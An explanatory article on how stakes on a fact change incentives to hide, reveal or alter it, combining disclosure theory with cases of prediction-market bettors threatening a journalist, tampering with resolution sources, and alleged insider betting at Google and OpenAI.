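# How putting a stake on a fact changes who hides it and who reveals it

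## How a stake changes who gains by hiding or revealing a fact

Information economics is the study of situations in which some people know things that others do not. Much of it concerns whether people disclose what they know, which depends largely on the consequences of the fact for them and others. A *stake* is money, rank, reputation or legal consequence that depends on what a fact turns out to be. Bets, prizes, league tables, and rules that take effect once a measurement passes some level all attach stakes to facts. People may ignore a fact for years, but once it has a stake, some gain by revealing it, others gain by hiding it, and occasionally someone gains by changing the record.

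Many recent examples come from artificial intelligence, because a lot of money and policy now depends on a few numbers and dates. One is a new AI model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. If nobody outside the lab cares about the score, an engineer may mention it to a friend without doing any harm. Suppose instead that investors and customers react to the score, and that a prediction market (a market in contracts that pay out if a stated event happens) has opened on whether it will pass 80%.

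The lab is now a *holder*, meaning a person or organisation that knows the fact before others do. Each employee who has seen the result is also a holder, and an employee's interests may differ from the lab's. Outsiders, mainly investors and traders, would pay to know the result early. The *resolution source* is the report, dataset or person whose record settles a bet or question, and here it might be whoever runs the public ranking of models. Rival labs may have no bet on the score, but they look for hints of how far behind they are, both in what is published and in what is conspicuously missing.

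The effect of a stake on who reveals a fact is different from Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure gets worse once people aim at it. A school that drills its pupils for the exam raises their marks without teaching them much more. In that case the measured thing changes, or at least its connection with the measure does. A stake can change who reveals a fact without changing the fact itself. A large bet on Tuesday's rain at an airport doesn't affect the rain, but it gives a forecaster with an unusually good model a reason to keep the forecast private, at least until the bet is placed. It also gives the person who reads the rain gauge power over who wins. The two problems often occur together, as when a lab trains on the test questions and also publishes only its good scores. Even with a better test, whoever holds the result can still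 withhold it.

### What early knowledge is worth

In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) gives the classic explanation of why someone would go to great lengths to learn a fact that everyone will know next week. He distinguishes foreknowledge of facts that will become plain to everyone in time, such as tomorrow's weather, from discovery of facts that stay hidden unless someone investigates, such as the melting point of a new alloy. The whole advantage of foreknowledge comes from learning the fact before others do.

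His worked example is a community of identical people who each have 100 units of corn now. Next period, each will have 200 units if the harvest is good and 80 if it is bad, and everyone puts the chance of a good harvest at 60%. People can trade claims to future corn that pay only after one kind of harvest. Before any news arrives, a good-harvest claim costs 0.3 units of present corn. A bad-harvest claim costs more, 0.5 units, because corn would then be scarce. Each person's total wealth at these prices is 200 units of present corn.

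One person learns privately that the harvest will be good. This person's 80 bad-harvest claims are worthless, but nobody else knows that, so they still sell for 40 units of present corn, which buys 133 extra good-harvest claims. A bolder person with the same information puts the entire 200 into good-harvest claims at 0.3 and then tells everyone. The price jumps to 0.5, and that person's wealth rises to 333.

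Suppose instead that the whole community hears the news at the same moment. Only prices change. Everyone owns the same corn and has the same tastes, so nobody has a reason to trade, and the news doesn't affect the harvest. Hirshleifer calculated an expected utility of 9.54 with no information, 10.21 for a lone informed person who only rearranges consumption, 10.88 for a lone informed person who speculates, and 9.54 again when everyone gets the news together. Whatever a lone informed person gains comes from the neighbours, so he concluded that the community should pay a knowledgeable outsider nothing for the news.

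The order of events in the speculative case matters for everything that follows. The holder hides the fact while buying and has every reason to publicise it afterwards. Same person, same fact, and the incentive flips the moment the position is in place. So a sudden burst of candour is weak evidence that the holder had been candid all along. (Hirshleifer also considered selling the information itself, which could pay even better because the holder's own wealth no longer limits the gain. The trouble is proving to a buyer that one has it. Anyone can claim to know.)

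Real economies also produce goods, so early news can help people plan. Hirshleifer accounted for this by adding production to the example. Each person can now make a small investment that yields 2.5 extra units of corn, but must choose beforehand whether it pays off after a good harvest or after a bad one. At the original prices the bad-harvest version is more profitable, so everyone picks it. Even someone who privately knows the harvest will be good picks it, because claims to bad-harvest corn still sell at the old price, though that person knows they will be worthless. Prices change only when the news becomes public, and investments change with them. Publication therefore makes the knowledge useful to society, but a person still gains far more from being the only one who knows than from everyone knowing.

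The size of the stake also does not track the importance of the fact. In Hirshleifer's example, a minor change in locomotive technology leads planners to choose a different route for a railway, so land values soar in one valley and collapse in the next. Betting can also lead people to pay more to establish a fact than it is worth to society. In another of his examples, it costs $100 to run a horse race, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure of having the best horse expects to make $90 from betting on it, which is too little to pay for the race. Several owners who are equally sure can split the bill and run the race, even though most of them are wrong.

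People can also be willing to pay to keep a fact hidden for a while. If they hold different assets and the news arrives before they can trade, some become richer and others poorer by luck. Hirshleifer showed that a community of cautious people would pay the outsider not to speak until they had traded, to avoid that gamble.

Hirshleifer saw practical limits to this. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years on mostly fruitless lawsuits over the patent, could in principle have made his money by speculating on cotton land and warehouses instead. But he might have had little capital, and many other things could have moved the price of cotton. Hirshleifer thought the most important limitation was the lack of markets in claims on specific events. Prediction markets offer such claims, so someone in Whitney's position today who knows that a particular thing will happen can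 bet on it without also betting on how war, weather and fashion will affect prices. Thin trading still limits the winnings, but the obstacle Hirshleifer thought most serious is now much smaller.

### Why silence can give a fact away

Hirshleifer's lone speculator has an advantage because nobody suspects there is anything to tell. But often the audience knows that someone has the information. For example, everyone knows that a company has seen its own test results, so its silence is a kind of evidence about them.

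Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the point with a box that holds anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many there are, and may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. The buyer always assumes the worst that is consistent with the statement, so a seller who expects this may as well tell the whole truth. Economists call this *unravelling*.

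A classroom example from Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, helps explain the name. Students have grade averages spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only those above 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer then expects a silent student to have an average of 2.9. That underestimates everyone between 2.9 and 3.8, so they reveal theirs too. The expected average of a silent student falls to 2.45, everyone above 2.45 reveals theirs, and so on down to the bottom. The general proof works the same way. Whatever price the silent receive, anyone with better news than that price implies will reveal it. Those who stay silent are then worth less than the price on average, so the price must fall until it reaches the worst possible value.

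Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. In equilibrium the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. The result requires several conditions to hold at once. Disclosure must be free. The audience must be able to check the claim, know that the holder has the fact, and assume the worst if the holder stays silent. The holder must also care about little except being thought well of right now. If these conditions always held, secrets of this kind would be rare and we would hardly need disclosure laws.

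Anyone can check how many oranges are in a seller's box by counting them, but a third party can't verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Grossman's remedy for such cases uses a stake to get the truth out. The seller guarantees a visible outcome that depends on the hidden quality. For example, a manufacturer promises to pay if the car breaks down, or a lawyer charges $1,000 for a lost case and $10,000 for a won one. If the seller won't put money behind the claim, buyers can draw the same conclusion they drew from the unlabelled apple box.

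Milgrom pointed out that the buyer has to be able to verify both the facts in the report and the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. In a second version of his model, the buyer can absorb only some of the salesman's facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes the other facts are less favourable, so the buyer isn't exactly fooled but never learns what those facts are. Milgrom left open the harder case, in which the buyer doesn't know how many facts there were to begin with. Readers face this case when someone runs many tests in private and publishes a few.

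Unravelling also stalls if the holder might really not know. In the economist Ronald Dye's 1985 analysis, managers with bad news can hide among managers who have no news. Since those with no news are about average, silence is no longer damning. Smith's lecture gives the equation for the cut-off below which an informed holder keeps quiet. If the value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the cut-off is about 0.31 when there is a one-in-five chance that the holder knows nothing, and about 0.41 when that chance is one half. Smith suggests that this model suits drug trials, whose results arrive at times that outsiders cannot predict. It probably suits a lot of internal testing at AI companies for the same reason, since a company's claim that it hasn't run an evaluation is hard to disprove.

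### What happens when telling has a price

The other standard reason for silence is that disclosing a fact may require a paid audit or give a competitor useful information. Robert Verrecchia modelled the consequences in 1983, and *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) summarises his model. A manager knows something about the value of an asset and can reveal it at a fixed cost. If the manager keeps quiet, traders cannot tell whether the news was bad or was good but not good enough to justify the expense. They therefore price the asset higher than they would if silence always meant the worst news, so the manager does not always disclose.

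Verrecchia used a bell curve, but a flat distribution makes the arithmetic easy. Let the value of the fact to its holder, once the audience believes it, be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to $s$. The number $s$ then measures the stake: it is the gap between the worst result and the best. Let disclosure cost $c$. Call the cut-off $T$. A holder exactly at the cut-off gets the same from speaking as from keeping quiet. Speaking yields $T - c$. Keeping quiet yields whatever the audience thinks the silent are worth on average, which is $T/2$, since their values run evenly from 0 to $T$. So

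$$T - c = \frac{T}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad T = 2c.$$

The holder withholds every value below $2c$. These make up a share $2c/s$ of the possible values, or all of them if $2c$ is at least $s$.

Suppose revealing the fact costs $c = 0.1$. If the stake $s$ is 0.2, a holder with the best possible result nets only 0.1 by revealing it, the same as by staying silent, so everything stays hidden. If $s = 1$, the cut-off is still 0.2, but that is now only a fifth of the range. A holder with a value of 0.15 stays silent, because speaking would net 0.05 and silence is worth 0.1, while a holder with a value of 0.5 speaks. Raising the stake fivefold therefore replaces total secrecy with disclosure across 80% of the range.

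But the cost may grow with the stake. If it grows in proportion to the stake, say $c = 0.3s$, the cut-off is $0.6s$, and three fifths of the range stays hidden whatever the size of the stake. If the cost grows faster than the stake, a bigger stake means more secrecy. The last column below shows this with a cost of $0.3s^2$.

| Stake $s$ | Share hidden, cost fixed at 0.1 | Share hidden, cost $0.3s$ | Share hidden, cost $0.3s^2$ |
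|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 60% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 10% | 60% | 100% |

All that matters in this model is the ratio of the cost to the stake. So "will raising the stakes make people more secretive?" has no general answer, and anyone who offers one is assuming something about costs. (Dye's case behaves like the middle column. If the chance of an uninformed holder stays the same, the cut-off scales with $s$ and the hidden share does not budge.)

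The first column is probably realistic for checking costs, since an auditor's fee has little to do with how much is riding on the audit. Losses to rivals may not fit it. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) studies firms for which a wider gap between what insiders and outsiders know also means a higher cost of disclosure. In Smith's account, much depends on what the news tells competitors. A firm is glad to announce that its own costs have fallen, because competitors tend to retreat. But if the good news is that demand for everyone's product is booming, announcing it hurts the firm because competitors expand. Something similar can happen between AI labs. In Ding's model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a safety warning also reveals something about the sender's progress, so the more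 advanced labs withhold warnings more often.

Whether full disclosure is possible also depends on whether the cost of disclosing is tied to the stake or to the particular fact. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure is possible if and only if the fact's value minus the cost never falls below zero, with the worst value set at zero. A cost of 30% of the stake fails this condition because a holder with a poor result pays as much as one with a brilliant result. A cost of 30% of the fact's own value meets it because every holder keeps 70% of that value, so unravelling can continue down to the worst value.

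Zhu notes that competitive costs may fade over time. If they do, the cut-off falls, and facts that were once too costly to reveal come out late. But facts can also go out of date. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), holders can pay to prove how recent their observation is. Those with recent observations pay, while those with sufficiently old ones keep quiet.

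These models predict the right directions under their own assumptions, but some of those predictions are fragile. Verrecchia found in 1990 that firms disclose more as uncertainty about their value grows, which is roughly what the first column of the table shows. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) shows that this may not hold when the audience takes in the disclosure with some error. Managers also volunteer bad news quite often, and Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic which found that the standard models cannot account for how often they do it. Smith's explanations are that managers want a reputation for being forthcoming and fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news. Both are stakes on the act of hiding rather than on the fact itself. This is encouraging for people who write rules, because it means that staying silent can be made riskier, just as telling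 can.

Another result in Smith's lecture is that disclosure does not raise the price the holder receives, averaged over all the values the fact might take, because the audience is right on average with or without it. Disclosure only adds a cost. With $s = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, the holder discloses four times in five and so loses 0.08 on average. A holder who could make a binding promise before seeing the result would therefore promise never to publish. The holder would do nearly as well by not running the test, provided outsiders could see that nobody had run it. If the public needs the fact, the time to get the holder to commit to publishing is before anyone knows the answer, and the holder will probably need something in return.

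### Four questions for each case

Almost everything so far assumes that the truth will come out or that somebody can check it. Apples can be counted, and the harvest arrives on schedule. Bets and rankings are less robust because their rewards depend on records that people write. Applying the theory to a real case therefore also takes some investigation, and four questions cover most of it.

1. **What was at stake?** The sum matters less than how it compares with the cost of telling, and whether that cost rises along with it. It also matters whether a stake hung on the act of hiding, such as a lawsuit or a ruined reputation.
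2. **Who held the fact?** An organisation and its employees can want opposite things. If the holder could bet, the date of the bet tells us more than the date of the announcement.
3. **Who could alter the record?** This might be the person who edits the resolution source, or the one who picks which results go into it. Such a person need not know anything early, since a bet will pay on whatever the record shows.
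4. **What did silence imply?** If telling was cheap and everyone knew that the holder had the fact, outsiders were entitled to assume the worst. If telling was expensive, or the holder might honestly not have known, they were not.

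## A missile report that settled a bet

On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, posted a short item on its liveblog. An Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, a city about 20 miles west of Jerusalem, and hurt nobody. The rescue services had told Fabian this, and a witness's dashcam video showed a large explosion in a wood about 500 metres from the nearest homes. He hadn't bet on any of it and didn't know that anyone else had.

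Other people had bet on it through Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, in a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Fabian (2026) reports in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* that the contract paid out on "Yes" if Iran launched a drone, missile or air strike on Israeli soil on 10 March, Israel time. Intercepted missiles did not count, "regardless of whether they land on Israeli territory or cause damage", but a warhead that hit an empty wood did. If nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, "No" won, according to *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, republishing a Washington Post story).

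Accounts differ on how much money was wagered. Fabian gives a total of more than $14 million. According to the Post's analysis of trading data, about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and another $7 million came in during the dispute that followed. The gap may come from how the money was counted, since a running total of trades can count the same contract each time it changes hands. The Post's figures are more useful here because they separate the money wagered before the explosion from the money wagered after it, which made up about 97% of the Post's total.

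### Five days of requests

The people who had bet on "No" had an argument, since the Israeli military's daily report mentioned no missile strikes on 10 March. Some bettors suggested that the explosion came from interception debris, although fragments do not normally explode with the force of hundreds of kilograms of explosives. That same day, a man calling himself Aviv emailed Fabian, claiming that the municipality and the ambulance service had corrected their reports and politely asking him to correct his. Fabian replied that, as far as he knew from the military, a warhead had landed.

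On Wednesday someone calling himself Daniel asked for the same change and promised that Fabian would "gain a good source". By Thursday Daniel wanted it done that morning, saying that The Economist was already quoting the report, though the outlet was actually The Economic Times, an Indian business site. Strangers began asking about the missile on Discord and X, and Fabian saw from their X profiles that they were Polymarket bettors. Somebody also circulated a screenshot of his emails with Daniel, doctored to make it look as if he had admitted that the missile was intercepted and promised a correction.

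Then a journalist at another outlet passed on an acquaintance's request without knowing why the acquaintance cared. When the journalist asked, the acquaintance admitted to betting on Polymarket and offered him a share of the winnings if he could get Fabian to change the report.

The threats started shortly after midnight on Sunday 15 March. A WhatsApp user calling himself Haim gave Fabian half an hour to correct the article, and later wrote that if Fabian made him and his associates lose $900,000, they would spend at least that much "to finish you". Haim also said Fabian could end the matter with money in his pocket. He described Fabian's neighbourhood and family, and later counted down the minutes.

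Fabian told the Post that he had thought about giving in, since the detail didn't really matter. He decided against it because the gamblers would have demanded other changes once they knew that threats worked. He went to the police, who opened an investigation, and then published the whole story, hoping to deter others from threatening journalists.

Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts involved and promised to give their details to the authorities. It did not answer Fabian's questions about whether it could help identify suspects or prevent such pressure in future. Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar introduced the BETS OFF Act on 17 March, partly in response to bets on American military action. Its full title refers to "sensitive operations and federal functions", which suggests that it mainly targets people who trade on secrets rather than those who pressure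 reporters. A second bill, the Death Bets Act from Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Mike Levin, would ban markets on war, assassination and death, according to AlienWP's *Polymarket Bettors Sent Death Threats to Reporter Over Iran-Israel Strike Prediction Market*.

### Why his wording was worth money

Fabian had published what he knew within minutes, so he was hardly a holder by the time the emails arrived. He mattered because he could still change the published record. Polymarket had not appointed him to settle anything. Accrue's *Which countries will Iran strike in March?* lists a related contract that names "a consensus of credible reporting" as its resolution source. For a harmless explosion in a wood, that consensus may amount to one correspondent and the outlets that quote him. Daniel complained that the report was "causing a chain of errors". He was probably wrong about the errors,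 but other accounts did depend on Fabian's report.

The 48-hour default made things worse because the "No" side didn't have to prove an interception, only to get rid of the confirmation. A retraction by Fabian, or a forged one, might have been enough. Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of a particular cryptocurrency token, and a voter who believed a correction was coming could vote "No" even if the article never changed.

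The odds also rewarded tampering, because the surer other traders are of the truth, the more someone can make by successfully changing the record. In mid-March Polyguana's *Will Iran strike Israel on March 10?* (2026) showed "Yes" at 99.75%, so a "No" contract paying $1 cost about a quarter of a cent. At that price $1,000 would buy 400,000 of them, if there were enough sellers. A trader who thought there was a one-in-fifty chance of frightening Fabian into a retraction that would flip the result would value each contract at two cents, eight times its price.

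Nobody had taken much care over the detail because it was unimportant. Fabian told the Post that he would not usually follow up a minor blast. The military's silence in its daily report was weak evidence because a missile that hits trees is easy to leave out. When the Post asked about the blast six days later, a spokesperson had nothing to add and promised to look into it. Particle.news' *Prediction Market Bettors Threatened Israeli Reporter Over Iran Strike Story* reports that the military later confirmed there was no interception, which would make Fabian right.

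If the reporter had been wrong, he would have been in an awkward position. Aviv's first email was the sort a newspaper should welcome, because it made a specific claim and named two bodies that had supposedly corrected themselves. But once millions of dollars depend on the answer, an honest correction looks as if the reporter gave in to pressure or took a bribe, so a reporter who discovers a real mistake has a reason to keep quiet about it.

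### A map and a thermometer

In at least one earlier case, somebody did change the record. Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by 15 November 2025. The outcome was decided by the online map of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. investingLive's *Event markets are begging to be gamed* (2025) put the wagers at $1.3 million. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that a fake Russian advance appeared on the map, the bet settled, and the advance then vanished. Some bettors stood to make as much as 33,000%, or $33,000 on a $100 bet, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. The institute disavowed the edit and removed an employee but said little else, so only the timing links the edit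 to the bet.

Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21?* (2025) gives the terms of a related contract. It paid "Yes" if any part of one intersection turned red on the institute's map before the deadline, even if control was later lost, so an editor would have needed to turn it red for only a few minutes. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* explains that the institute has since begun posting one notice while its staff are editing and another when the day's changes are final. Posting them takes almost no effort, but they only help if whoever settles the bet waits for the second notice.

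The suspected target in Paris was a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, whose readings settled daily bets on the city's weather. On 6 April 2026 it registered 22°C after an afternoon that had averaged 18°C, and a Polymarket user won $14,000. Nine days later it reached 22°C again, and a user won $20,000, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual April volume. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering. Weather enthusiasts suspected a battery-powered hairdryer, though nobody had confirmed the cause. If they were right, capping the size of bets would not be much of a defence, because even a win much smaller than $14,000 would exceed what a hairdryer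 costs.

### What safer rules would cost

A bet on the temperature in Paris could settle on the middle reading of several weather stations. For other bets, extra sources are harder to find and easier to misuse. One Myrnohrad contract, in Struct's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30?*, names a second map, made by the Ukrainian project DeepState, but only as a fallback if the institute's map is unavailable, so it can't catch a false edit while the institute's map is still online. DeepState never volunteered to referee bets, and it has objected to Polymarket's use of its data, as Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) reported.

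The rule for combining sources matters as much as their number. Suppose each source independently has a 10% chance of giving way to pressure or tampering. If "Yes" requires two sources to agree, the chance of a false "Yes" drops from 10% to 1%, which would have helped with Myrnohrad. But the chance of a false "No" rises to 19%, because a single retraction, which is what Fabian's correspondents wanted, is now enough to block a "Yes". With a majority of three, each error has a 2.8% chance. But it is hard to find three sources that don't copy one another, and only one reporter may have covered an explosion that hurt nobody.

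Polymarket could also rely more on official sources. A new contract on Iranian strikes that opened on 17 March lists government and military statements first among its sources, according to CryptoRank's *Iran military action against Israel on...?* (2026). It keeps the interception exception and the "No" default. Relying on official sources may take some pressure off reporters, but an army at war has its own reasons to hide where missiles land, and some of its members may be betting too. Israel had indicted a reservist in February for using classified information to bet.

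A panel can weigh evidence and throw out a forged email. Polymarket's token vote is a kind of panel, but its votes are weighted by tokens. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* cites Bloomberg reporting that nine wallets control more than half the tokens used in dispute votes. In a disputed vote described in Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution*, one option had 34.8% of the voting power but fewer than 6% of the voters. Some users in that dispute argued for "Yes" partly because the market price favoured it. That argument is circular, because the price is supposed to forecast the vote, and it gives a rich trader one more thing to manipulate.

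A small panel of named people, with no bets of their own, would avoid most of this. It would cost money, and its members would need protection from people like Haim. Any panel would also take time. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported that Polymarket delayed payouts on a contract with more than $115 million wagered while traders argued about when Ayatollah Ali Khamenei had died.

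The platform could instead give refunds when the answer is unclear. Its rival Kalshi in effect did this in a dispute over whether Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl was a "performance", according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). But refunds take winnings from people who were right, and they give anyone who is about to lose a reason to make the record unclear. Under that rule, Haim could have saved his money without a retraction, by raising enough doubt to trigger a refund.

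Stopping trades once the day in question is over seems better. Polymarket's contracts stay open during disputes, which is how $200,000 bet on a missile strike grew into more than $7 million bet on a question of wording. Closing the contract at midnight on 10 March would have kept most of that money out. However, traders would be unable to sell before the result is official, and the remaining $200,000 could still have tempted somebody.

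A platform that refuses to list questions about war removes the temptation there, but it gives up a lot of business. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026) reported $425.4 million in bets on geopolitics in the week to 1 March, about 18% of everything wagered on the site. A voluntary ban would also send some of that business to competitors. The public would lose any forecasts the prices contained. Those may be useful for a ceasefire months away, but it seems unlikely that anyone needed a forecast of whether an explosion that had already happened came from an intact missile.

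A less drastic option than refusing the whole subject is to ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on a detail that nobody would otherwise check. Fabian's post that day, quoted in NDTV's *Israeli Journalist Gets Death Threats After Reporting Missile Strike* (2026), described the strike as Iran's fourth ballistic missile attack of the day. Had the contract asked only whether Iran fired missiles at Israel on 10 March, both sides of the dispute would have given the same answer, and Aviv would have had no reason to write. The bet would have been duller, because during a missile war the answer is obvious on most days.

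## Insider bets on a search ranking and on AI launch dates

Every December Google publishes Year in Search, its list of the year's top trending searches, including the people its users looked up most. Until recently, few people outside Google had a reason to want the results early, and a leak would have spoilt only a small surprise. In or around October 2025, Polymarket opened contracts on the list, so anyone who could see the results early could now make money from them. Law360 reported that one contract was on the question "Will Pope Leo XIV be the #1 searched person?"

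On 27 May 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed a complaint against Michele Spagnuolo, a 36-year-old Italian software engineer at Google who lives in Switzerland. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" in red and bet under the name AlphaRaccoon. He allegedly risked $2,754,092 between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made a profit of about $1.2 million. He entered no plea at his first hearing, and no jury has yet heard the evidence.

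An insider who bets on a search ranking or an AI launch date only has to read the record before everyone else, and doesn't need to change it as the bettors who threatened Emanuel Fabian over a missile report did.

### What the engineer allegedly saw

The internal data was a running count that could still change. According to the law firm Sidley's note on the case, *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), AlphaRaccoon first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person, then switched to the singer D4vd after the data changed. Traders then gave D4vd almost no chance. Entrepreneur, citing the New York Post, reports that the most lucrative bet was $381 on D4vd, placed three hours after AlphaRaccoon looked at the data. At half a cent per contract, for example, $381 would buy 76,200 contracts, each paying $1 if the bet won.

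Most of the money can't have gone on long shots, though. A profit of $1.2 million on $2.75 million is a return of about 44%, which is what a trader gets by paying an average of 70 cents for contracts that all pay $1. Sidley counts roughly 25 contracts and describes the alleged results as near-perfect, so much of the money probably went on outcomes that other traders already thought likely, perhaps that some celebrity would not come top. The insider's advantage on such bets is certainty. Someone who merely thinks a 70-cent contract is decent value is unlikely to put millions into bets on a list of celebrities.

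AlphaRaccoon may not have been the only trader who knew. A Google spokesperson said that the engineer had used "a tool available to all employees", according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026), so anyone at Google could have looked up the answer. Google also curates the list that was used to resolve the market. The staff who curate it could in principle have changed the answer as well as read it, though prosecutors do not accuse Spagnuolo of doing so.

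The trades soon led people to speculate online that AlphaRaccoon worked at Google, and Spagnuolo then allegedly removed the username from the account. By March 2026, Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) was reporting that somebody appeared to have bet on the list with advance knowledge of the results. Google had no comment at the time.

### What the list was worth to Google

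Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) lists three counts: commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The laundering count concerns the proceeds of the wire fraud, so it probably fails if the wire fraud count does.

Wire fraud requires the defendant to have taken property, and a company's secrets are not always property. Sidley describes the precedent prosecutors have to overcome, which involved a former executive at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who bought collectibles knowing that its homepage was about to feature them. A jury convicted him, but a federal appeals court vacated the conviction in July 2025. It held that confidential business information is property only if it has independent economic value to the business, much as a trade secret does, and taking it causes commercial harm.

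The sums bet on Polymarket therefore don't settle this count, because prosecutors have to show what the name at the top of the list was worth to Google rather than to traders. They allege in their complaint that Google devotes significant resources to the campaign, that a coordinated announcement brings in users and advertising, and that an early leak would lose it some of both. Spagnuolo's lawyers reply that the information had no commercial value to Google, in effect arguing that the fact was trivial even though other people bet on it.

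Google's remark that every employee could open the tool may slightly weaken the case that the information in it was a valuable secret, since companies usually restrict access to their most valuable secrets. The claim of harm is also slightly weak, because the bets could spoil the announcement only by revealing the result, and a trader who wants to keep buying cheaply has good reason to hide it.

A commodities fraud charge doesn't raise the property question. Prosecutors have to show that he used important nonpublic information, in breach of a duty, to trade a swap, a type of financial contract. The definition they rely on covers contracts that pay out on events "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Sidley thinks such a consequence will be harder to show for a search ranking than in the case against Gannon Van Dyke, an American soldier whom prosecutors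 accuse of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Maduro's removal could have affected world oil prices, whereas the ranking seems to affect mainly Google's own revenue.

On 2 September 2026 Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), quoting Wired, reports their argument that if these bets were swaps, so is a charity raffle or a wager on a local ping-pong match. The lawyers also argue that the United States has no authority over a foreigner in Zurich who used a foreign platform. Polymarket has its headquarters in New York, but a Panama-based entity technically runs the site he used. Todd Phillips, an expert on financial regulation, told Wired that the dispute over swaps would probably reach the Supreme Court, because the states suing prediction markets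 make the same argument.

As of early December, there seems to have been no ruling on the motion. Van Dyke, who has pleaded not guilty, is further along, with a trial date of 7 December 2026. The judge in his case refused to dismiss the charges and left the question of whether the bets were swaps for trial, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). A verdict there would not decide Spagnuolo's case, but a finding that bets on the fall of a president are not swaps would seriously weaken the commodities charge against him, because the fall of a president is the clearer example of an event with economic consequences.

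### Bets on AI launches

The release date of an AI model is more useful to know than the name of a popular singer, because rivals can plan around it. It is also a decision rather than a measurement. A manager with money on "not before Friday" could find a reason to hold back a Thursday launch, though there is no sign that anyone has done so. (Polymarket users also bet on which company's model will top a public ranking, where the people who run the ranking matter too.)

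In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information found that four of these accounts had together made over $13,000. That is suspicious, but it is weak evidence of insider betting, because rumours about AI releases circulate all the time and some of the people who bet on them will be right.

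Unusual Whales, a financial data company, looked for such bets over several years. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, or pseudonymous trading accounts, as probably made by someone with inside knowledge of OpenAI. The bets covered the release dates of GPT-5, the Sora video generator and other products, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which summarises a Wired report. In the most striking case, 13 wallets with no earlier activity staked a total of $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser in 2025. All 13 were less than 40 hours old when OpenAI unveiled the browser.

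The wallets behind the browser bets carry no names, so flagging them relies on behaviour. A wallet looks suspicious if it is new, has no trading history, and makes a large bet shortly before the news. The average stake in the browser group was nearly $24,000. Newcomers to a betting site don't usually stake that much on a browser's release date, so at least one bettor very probably had advance information. But the wallets might belong to thirteen people or to one, and a contractor or a journalist with an early briefing would leave the same trail as an employee.

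People who flag wallets can also mistake luck for inside knowledge, particularly if they start from winning bets. Suppose 2,000 new wallets each make one bet at 10 cents, and all the prices are fair. About 200 will win, and each of those will look like a new account with inside knowledge. A better test is to select wallets by age and bet size, without looking at the results, and then check whether they win more often than the prices implied.

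An employer can investigate more thoroughly, because it can question its staff and check who opened which documents. In February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee after an internal investigation found that the person had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee, and nobody has publicly tied the dismissal to any of the 60 wallets.

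### How a bet gives the secret away

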